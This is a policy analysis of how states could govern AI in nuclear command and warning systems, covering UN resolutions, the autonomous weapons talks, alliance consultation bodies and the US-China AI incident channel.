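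A year later, in resolution 80/58, the Assembly decided to hold three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026, open to companies, academics and campaigners as well as governments. The meeting could discuss proposals for rules but could not adopt any, and the UN's disarmament office would give the First Committee a factual summary. In UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), the Dutch delegate reported 63 co-sponsors and described a step-by-step approach with no fixed end point. Neither he nor the South Korean delegate mentioned nuclear weapons when presenting the draft resolution.

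The committee approved the draft on 6 November 2025 by 163 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Those figures come from an automatic transcript and may contain an error, but support was clearly much wider than for the draft on nuclear command, which received 115 votes the week before. India abstained on the nuclear draft but voted for this one. It objected only to the references to human rights law, which it does not accept as a source of obligations in armed conflict.

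This time the United States voted against. Its delegate said that the Trump administration would reject any UN effort to assert control over AI, and that the resolution risked leading to a global regime with power over American forces. The draft's main new element was only a three-day meeting, so the change of administration probably explains the reversal better than the text does. Three months later, the United States also declined to endorse the A Coruña document, which came from outside the UN, so its objection cannot have been only to the UN's involvement.

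Russia also opposed the draft, which it said promoted "an exclusively Western approach" through the idea of responsible use. It thought the UN Disarmament Commission could hold the same discussion at no extra cost. The UN secretariat had estimated that the Geneva meeting would add about $77,600 in costs, so money is unlikely to have been the main issue. Russia's stronger objection was that the exchanges might only repeat known positions. It said this had happened in May 2025, when a limited number of states took part in similar consultations in New York.

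Some supporters had complaints too. Mexico objected that governments had never agreed on what "responsible" means, and that the sponsors had resisted clear references to human control. Its delegate said countries should use new technology to foster human development, not to make "the military machinery more efficient". Egypt also wanted stronger language on human control.

RSIS reported that the Geneva exchanges were scheduled for June 2026. No public account can be found of what delegates said there about nuclear systems, or of what the Assembly's 2026 session decided about military AI in general. That October, however, 163 states in the committee backed a resolution on autonomous weapons that called for negotiations on an instrument, according to a Red Cross statement in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

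### The autonomous weapons talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that limits weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks a target without anyone having to approve the strike. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, as states do at NPT review conferences.

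On 4 September 2026, after three years of work, a group of government experts agreed on what it called a set of elements of an instrument. The group left open whether the instrument would be binding, as the chair of a later preparatory meeting noted (UN Transcripts). Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules. Seventy of them were parties to the convention, a majority of its members.

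The experts reached consensus partly by deleting disputed passages. Human Rights Watch reports that Russia, the United States and other states insisted on changes, and that the final text no longer refers to ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. An officer would want the last four qualities in a warning system. The experts affirmed that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. But Turkey said for the record, in a statement reproduced by UN Transcripts, that these terms create no new legal standards and should not require constant direct control of a weapon.

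The United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. Before the convention's review conference in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating rules that could prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. They did not get a mandate for binding rules, but on 21 November the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument within two years, as Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported. The experts will also recommend whether it should be legally binding.

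Governments now have a mandate to write an instrument, where before they could only list its possible elements, but Russia, the United States and Israel prevented a commitment to make it binding. *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante* (2026), in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, calls this the opening of formal negotiations, while the Los Angeles Times calls it an extension of existing talks, and both are partly right. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible.

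### What a rule on autonomous weapons would miss

The September report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by the system's operator. The table applies this description to five hypothetical systems that could affect nuclear risk.

| System | Would the rule cover it? | Why |
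|---|---|---|
| A drone that finds and attacks a staffed early-warning radar without approval | Yes | It chooses a target and kills people |
| Software that proposes a mobile missile launcher to a commander, who approves the strike | No | A person intervenes before the attack |
| Software that rates missile warnings for a president | No | It engages no target, and a person decides whether to launch |
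| A weapon that chooses and destroys an uncrewed satellite | Probably not | The attack itself kills nobody |
| A system that automatically fires nuclear missiles at preset targets | Probably not | The convention concerns conventional weapons, and people selected the targets in advance |

The rule would therefore not cover most AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), because that software is likely to advise people rather than attack. A president who launched missiles because of a faulty AI assessment would still satisfy the rule's requirement for human intervention. The governments at Seoul recognised this difference and listed AI-enabled weapons and decision support for combat operations as separate subjects for attention.

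The exclusion of nuclear weapons themselves is less certain than the table suggests. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December, has brackets around the phrase limiting the definition to the convention's scope, which means that delegates had not agreed on it. Even without that phrase, a protocol to a treaty on conventional weapons would be a weak basis for regulating nuclear launches.

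The definition could also cover more than its drafters intended. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari points out that earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, meaning parts that a weapon needs to work. The final text requires only that the components operate together. In a network, a sensor may find a target, a program may analyse the data and a separate weapon may attack. Sari argues that the sensor and the program could then count as parts of the weapon system, even if they had other uses.

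On that reading, the rule could apply to a platform such as NATO's Maven if the alliance connected it to a weapon that attacked without approval, and even to a warning satellite that supplied target locations to such a weapon. Sari notes that governments might then have to conduct a legal review of these components under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States is not a party to that protocol, and a legal review would in any case assess whether a weapon can be used lawfully, not how often a satellite gives a false alarm.

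The autonomous weapons talks could reduce nuclear risk in a narrower way, by requiring human judgement before a conventional strike on a staffed radar or command post. This would partly address a concern Pakistan raised in 2025, that AI used outside nuclear command could cause escalation. The requirement would help most if commanders also knew whether the site had a nuclear role.

### Is a broader forum worth losing the nuclear sentence?

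There is some evidence that dropping nuclear language brings in more states. The Political Declaration gained dozens of endorsements after the United States removed the sentence on nuclear weapons from the text. In the First Committee, the draft resolution on military AI in general received about 48 more votes than the one on AI in nuclear command. A broad text also covers conventional targeting and surveillance, where AI is spreading faster than in nuclear forces and where a mistake could provoke a nuclear-armed state.

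The REAIM summits are evidence against the bargain. The Seoul document, which included the nuclear sentence, had about sixty supporters, including the United States. The A Coruña document, which left it out, had 45, and the United States was not among them. Removing the sentence was therefore not enough to win either great power's support. The wording may still have had some effect, because much else changed between the two summits, including the American government and its relations with Europe.

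Talks that attract more states also do not necessarily attract more nuclear-armed ones. The convention on conventional weapons includes Russia and the United States, but its consensus rule lets them remove text they dislike. The terms "traceability" and "explainability" disappeared from the experts' report in September, but both are in the A Coruña document, which neither Russia nor the United States endorsed. Non-nuclear states have to choose between stronger practices that fewer of the powerful countries accept and weaker ones that more of them might follow.

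The Seoul sentence is worth keeping because it covers the steps that inform a nuclear decision and the United States and many of its allies have already accepted it. The Netherlands and South Korea could include it in their next General Assembly draft. A government that objected to it could ask for a separate vote on that paragraph, which would put its objection on record. REAIM has no such vote, so a sentence can be dropped between summits without any government having to explain why. REAIM's future is also uncertain. RSIS noted that the A Coruña summit ended without any indication of whether another would follow in 2027.

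A trade could still make sense if a nuclear-armed state offered something specific in return, such as a commitment to test its warning software and report failures. That commitment would probably do more to prevent a false alarm from leading to a launch than another general promise of human control. No nuclear-armed state is known to have made such an offer in these talks.

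## What can allies obtain inside their alliances and from nuclear powers directly?

An ally can privately ask a nuclear power for things that no government would accept in a public text, such as details of how it tests its warning software. Umbrella states already have regular meetings where they can ask, and several have radars, bases or procurement budgets that matter to the United States. No public record shows that any of them has used these to set a condition on AI in a nuclear-relevant system. States outside the alliances depend more on diplomacy between the nuclear powers. The main new development is a US–China channel for AI incidents, which the two governments announced in September 2026 but have not yet defined.

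### Where allies already discuss nuclear weapons

| Body | Who takes part | What an ally can ask for | What stays with the nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO Nuclear Planning Group, since 1966 | Defence ministers of every NATO member except France, deciding by consensus | Changes in nuclear policy, safety practices and information systems | The order to use American or British weapons |
| US–South Korean Nuclear Consultative Group, since 2023 | Senior defence officials | Consultation in a crisis, joint exercises, planning for conventional support | The order, the targets and most of the nuclear plan |
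| US–Japan Extended Deterrence Dialogue, since 2010 | Foreign and defence ministry officials | Briefings, exercises, a hearing for Japan's views | All nuclear planning and the order |
| NORAD, since 1958 | An American commander and a Canadian deputy, who answer to both governments | Joint rules for air and missile warning | Missile defence and any nuclear response |

The Nuclear Planning Group's agenda already includes the communications and information systems that support nuclear weapons, so a minister could raise AI without seeking a new mandate. Allies have obtained changes through the group before. At Montebello, Canada, in October 1983, its ministers agreed to withdraw 1,400 American warheads from Europe, after a group of officials had spent about two years studying which weapons the alliance needed. An ally that wanted limits on warning software would probably need similar staff work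 to support its request.

NATO says its nuclear missions would require the group's political approval as well as authorisation from the American president and the British prime minister. This does not give allies a veto over American weapons, because the president could order a strike outside NATO. But some allies, including Belgium, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, supply aircraft and crews to carry American bombs, and each could keep its own aircraft on the ground.

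South Korea has a narrower promise from the United States, which undertook in the 2023 Washington Declaration to "make every effort to consult" it on any nuclear use on the Korean Peninsula. South Korea's best opportunity to ask about AI is its plan to support American nuclear operations with conventional forces. Each side will need the other's data for that, and can reasonably ask which software produced it.

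Japan has no part in planning nuclear strikes, so in its dialogue with American officials it can ask questions but has little to withhold as leverage. It has more influence over the missile data the two countries share.

Canada has the strongest position of the four because its officers help run the warning centre. The NORAD agreement calls for a review at least every four years, and either government can request one sooner. Canada could use a review to propose that only a person may assign a warning's confidence level. This rule would cover NORAD's own assessments but not those of STRATCOM, which receives satellite data directly.

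### Practical levers

| Lever | Earlier example | Public record on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on sensor data | Turkey's condition on data from an American radar, 2011 | None |
| Consent for bases and radars | Danish and Greenlandic approval of a radar upgrade, 2004 | None |
| Test and audit rights in contracts | Acceptance trials for aircraft | Proposals; NATO's terms with Palantir are not public |
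| NATO technical standards | Common formats for exchanging radar tracks | General principles, and work on a certification standard |
| Exercises with planted failures | Exercises with jammed communications | No known nuclear exercise with a planted AI failure |
| Parliamentary oversight | Turkish refusal to admit US troops, 2003 | Dutch parliament's call for an alternative to Palantir |

A condition on sensor data becomes hard to enforce once software has combined the data with other feeds. When Turkey agreed to host an American radar for NATO's missile defence in 2011, its ministers said Israel would not receive the data, but American officials said they might combine data from any of their radars around the world. An ally that wants people to check its radar tracks would therefore do better to require the check before the data leaves its territory.

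Host governments already have some rights over what happens at US bases on their territory. Under a 2004 agreement on the radar base in northern Greenland, the United States must consult and inform Denmark and Greenland before making significant changes to its military operations or facilities there. Australia applies a policy of "full knowledge and concurrence" to Pine Gap, which means its government must understand and approve each capability at the base, but not every use of that capability. Neither arrangement clearly covers a software update, which could change what a warning officer sees without altering any equipment. A host could ask the United States to agree that a new AI model counts as a significant change or a new capability.

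It matters who decides when consultation is due. Under a 1960 understanding, the United States must consult Japan before making major changes in the equipment of its forces there, which mainly means bringing in nuclear weapons. The Japanese government says the United States has never requested such a consultation.

Purchase contracts can be more precise than basing agreements. Gupta proposes that they forbid suppliers to withdraw service unilaterally during a conflict and require them to disclose any material change in a model's ability or accuracy. Suppliers would also have to disclose the model's design and the sources of its training data, and accept legal responsibility if AI-assisted targeting harmed civilians. None of these terms is specific to nuclear weapons. A buyer of a warning tool would also want the right to test each new version on its own recordings of false alarms before staff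 used it.

A contract cannot fully protect a buyer from the supplier's government. Gupta gives the example of Planet Labs, an American satellite imaging company. At the White House's request, it stopped releasing pictures of Iran and the surrounding war zone, except case by case.

AI suppliers' published terms contain little about nuclear command. Meta's acceptable-use policy for its Llama models prohibits military uses and, in the same clause, nuclear applications. Meta made an exception for American national security agencies in November 2024 and later extended it to NATO and several allies, but did not explain in its announcements whether the exception covered nuclear warning or command. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put frontier AI on its classified networks. It is not publicly known whether these agreements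 restrict nuclear uses. A supplier's refusal might achieve little anyway. When the Pentagon broke with Anthropic in March, OpenAI took its place within hours, according to Gupta.

NATO standards could spread one ally's good practice to the others, because equipment has to follow common formats to work on the alliance's networks. In February 2023 NATO's review board for data and AI began work on a certification standard for responsible AI. No published version deals with missile warning. Members could add a requirement that every fused track list its original sensors and the software that processed it. An officer could then see whether two confirmations had passed through the same model. Each government decides whether to apply a NATO standard, so the requirement would work best if the alliance also made it a condition for connecting to the network.

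Joint exercises would be one of the cheapest options for allies, and they would test crews as well as software. Organisers could feed a false launch into the AI tool while leaving the raw radar data correct, then record how long each crew took to notice and whether anyone telephoned the radar site. As with tests on simulated attacks, a few successful runs would prove little. Even if 20 crews all caught the fault, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

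Parliaments can make some of these conditions binding at home. The German parliament's budget committee has long reviewed individual defence purchases above €25 million, so it could refuse money for a command system that lacks audit rights. Its members would need secure briefings to judge whether the military had complied. The Dutch parliament's vote on Palantir was about dependence on a foreign supplier. Its members have not publicly demanded error rates or tests of the software's effect on nuclear risk, though both would be reasonable requests.

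### What pressing too hard could cost

A nuclear power can respond to an ally's conditions by withdrawing access. In March 2025 the United States suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week to pressure it over peace talks. When Turkey refused to admit American troops in 2003, it lost a large aid package and its relations with the United States were strained for years. The United States still invaded Iraq, but without the northern front it had wanted. An ally that lost warning data in a dispute over software would be less safe than one that received data processed by a tool it had not tested.

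Public conditions could also weaken deterrence. An adversary that saw allies argue about sharing data might doubt that they would act together in a war. Checks would cause delay as well. Some North Korean missiles could reach Seoul in about five minutes, so a one-minute check on every track would use up about a fifth of the warning time.

Unreliable warning systems also weaken deterrence. If most alarms are false, leaders may learn to discount them and hesitate over a real one. Deterrence also depends on an adversary believing that it will be safe if it does not attack. An adversary that thinks a software error might trigger a missile strike on it anyway has less reason to hold back in a crisis. Voters in an allied country might also turn against hosting a radar whose false alarm had nearly started a war.

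This reply justifies demands for testing, source records and independent confirmation, which make warnings more credible, but not withholding live data during a crisis. The best time to ask is when the nuclear power wants something from the ally, such as permission to upgrade a radar or money for a joint system. An ally is also more credible if it applies the same rules to its own software. Canada, for instance, could publish test requirements for its new Arctic radar before asking the United States to accept them at NORAD.

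### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

China and the United States announced an AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. China's announcement, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), and the White House fact sheet, quoted in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), agree on the substance. The governments would exchange views on AI's risks and benefits in the dialogue, which next meets in November, and tell each other about incidents through the separate channel. The United States calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue because Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI.

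The US-China AI dialogue grew out of trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports, citing China's commerce ministry, that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set it up under their economic consultations and had already held a first session. Both men have direct access to their leaders, which could help in an emergency. But neither runs a warning network or commands forces, and no public document gives the two defence ministries a role.

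The incident channel had almost no published rules. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the White House announcement, noted that the channel had no starting date and that the governments had not said which incidents would justify using it or what information they would share. The subjects Bessent suggested for later talks, as listed in Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, were AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, and did not include nuclear command.

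Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for a US-China channel to work, each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and probably assign technical staff. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, said in the same article that news of an incident affecting nuclear command and control should quickly reach both leaders.

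Triolo's first step would not work for a military warning system, because the government itself would have to admit the failure. A useful rule would call for a message only when the failure had visible effects, such as bombers leaving their bases after a false alarm. The sender could explain that the movement was a mistake and was over, without describing the fault. This would tell the other side what it most needed to know and reveal little it could exploit.

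A channel also helps only if the other side answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon in February 2023, China declined a call from the US defence secretary to his Chinese counterpart. Officials could test an AI channel with regular practice messages, so that they could at least rule out a technical fault if the other side went silent during a crisis.

The US and Chinese governments went somewhat further in November. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being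 involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

If both governments accept this wording, it would go further than their 2024 affirmation, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It would also apply to a large conventional attack, including one on a base with a nuclear role. But "involved" is weaker than "in control", and a single strike on a radar might not count as a major operation. In the same interview, Bessent also gave a broader version, saying people would be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI. The two versions would put very different limits on targeting software.

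China has not confirmed either version. In Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that their countries should keep AI under human control. The account does not mention military operations. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that Trump announced "joint guardrails" on 20 November but gave no details of their content or timing. A week later, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. There is no public record that the officials' dialogue held its planned November session.

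Allies have no seat in the dialogue, although an incident could begin on their territory. Suppose software at a radar site in Japan falsely reported a Chinese launch, and American aircraft took off in response. Washington might explain this to Beijing before it told Tokyo. Japan could use its existing deterrence dialogue with the United States to ask for a promise that it will be notified at the same time as Beijing, and for failures of shared warning systems to be included in the US definition of an incident.

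### Talks among the five nuclear-weapon States

The five nuclear-weapon States have met since 2009, when Britain invited the others to London to discuss confidence-building and verification, and they take turns coordinating the meetings. Their most concrete joint product is a glossary of 227 nuclear terms, which a Chinese-led working group completed in 2015. Critics thought this was a modest result for several years of work. But an agreed definition of "human control" or "decision support" would remove one of Russia's stated reasons for opposing the General Assembly's resolution on AI in nuclear command, which was that governments do not agree on the terms.

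Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the meetings have mostly been among officials and experts and have produced little publicly. In September 2026, Kimball wrote that the nuclear-weapon States had not held sustained discussions on how each would apply the human-in-the-loop principle. He urged Trump and Xi to start high-level talks on nuclear risk and AI at their Washington summit, but they set up the trade-led dialogue instead.

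Three of the five took a small step in Shenzhen. After their first joint meeting, on 19 November, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin declared that they would "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" but set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China's foreign minister said the three would stay in contact at working level. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. None of its published commitments concerns AI.

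A three-way dialogue would include the largest arsenals but leave out Britain and France, whose pledges on human control are the most detailed after those of the United States. It would also leave out every ally whose territory might be at stake. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, rejected what he called a "Yalta format", a reference to the 1945 conference where the American, British and Soviet leaders settled much of Europe's future. European governments could ask Washington to consult NATO before each round, as it did before many US–Soviet arms talks. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea take part in neither format, so an agreement among the three or the five would not reduce the danger of an AI error in South Asia.

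### What third states can do

Third states can pay for and host work that rivals would not start on their own. Germany funded the research and workshops behind the report by Su and colleagues, and the European Union funded Saltini's policy brief. Saltini recommends that the EU lead discussion of nuclear AI at the REAIM summits, bring it into the NPT framework and commission research on which uses carry the highest risk. The EU has the money for the research, but leading the diplomacy would be harder because its members voted three different ways on resolution 80/23 and France could object to a common position on its own command system.

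Su and colleagues suggest using REAIM and the working groups of Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament, an American initiative that began in 2019. More than forty countries joined its first meeting, including India, Israel and Pakistan, which are outside the NPT. Finland and Germany led its group on interim measures to reduce nuclear risk. The initiative has been quiet recently, but officials could use its format to compare practices without negotiating a text.

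Technical groups can prepare for an agreement long before governments want one. In 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a group of scientists to work out how seismic stations could detect nuclear tests. The scientists ran worldwide trials in 1984 and 1991, and the negotiators of the 1996 test ban used their work. A similar group could design tests that use invented data to check warning software for false alarms, so no government would have to reveal its own data. The comparison is limited because outsiders can detect a nuclear explosion from another country but cannot observe a computer that way.

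A third state can also carry messages when rivals will not speak directly. Switzerland has represented American interests in Iran since 1980. In January 2020, after the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, the Swiss embassy in Tehran passed messages between the two governments over an encrypted link and helped them avoid a wider war. Messages took hours or days by this route, which would be too slow for a missile warning but fast enough for a government to explain why its forces had gone on alert.

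Governments trusted by both Washington and Beijing could propose a few rules for the incident channel. They might ask each side to name a contact who is on duty at all hours, send a practice message every month and report any alert caused by a software error. China says it wants the UN to have a central role in governing AI, so a sponsor of the General Assembly's resolution could invite both countries to present the channel's rules at the UN. Other nuclear-armed rivals, such as India and Pakistan, could then copy the rules.
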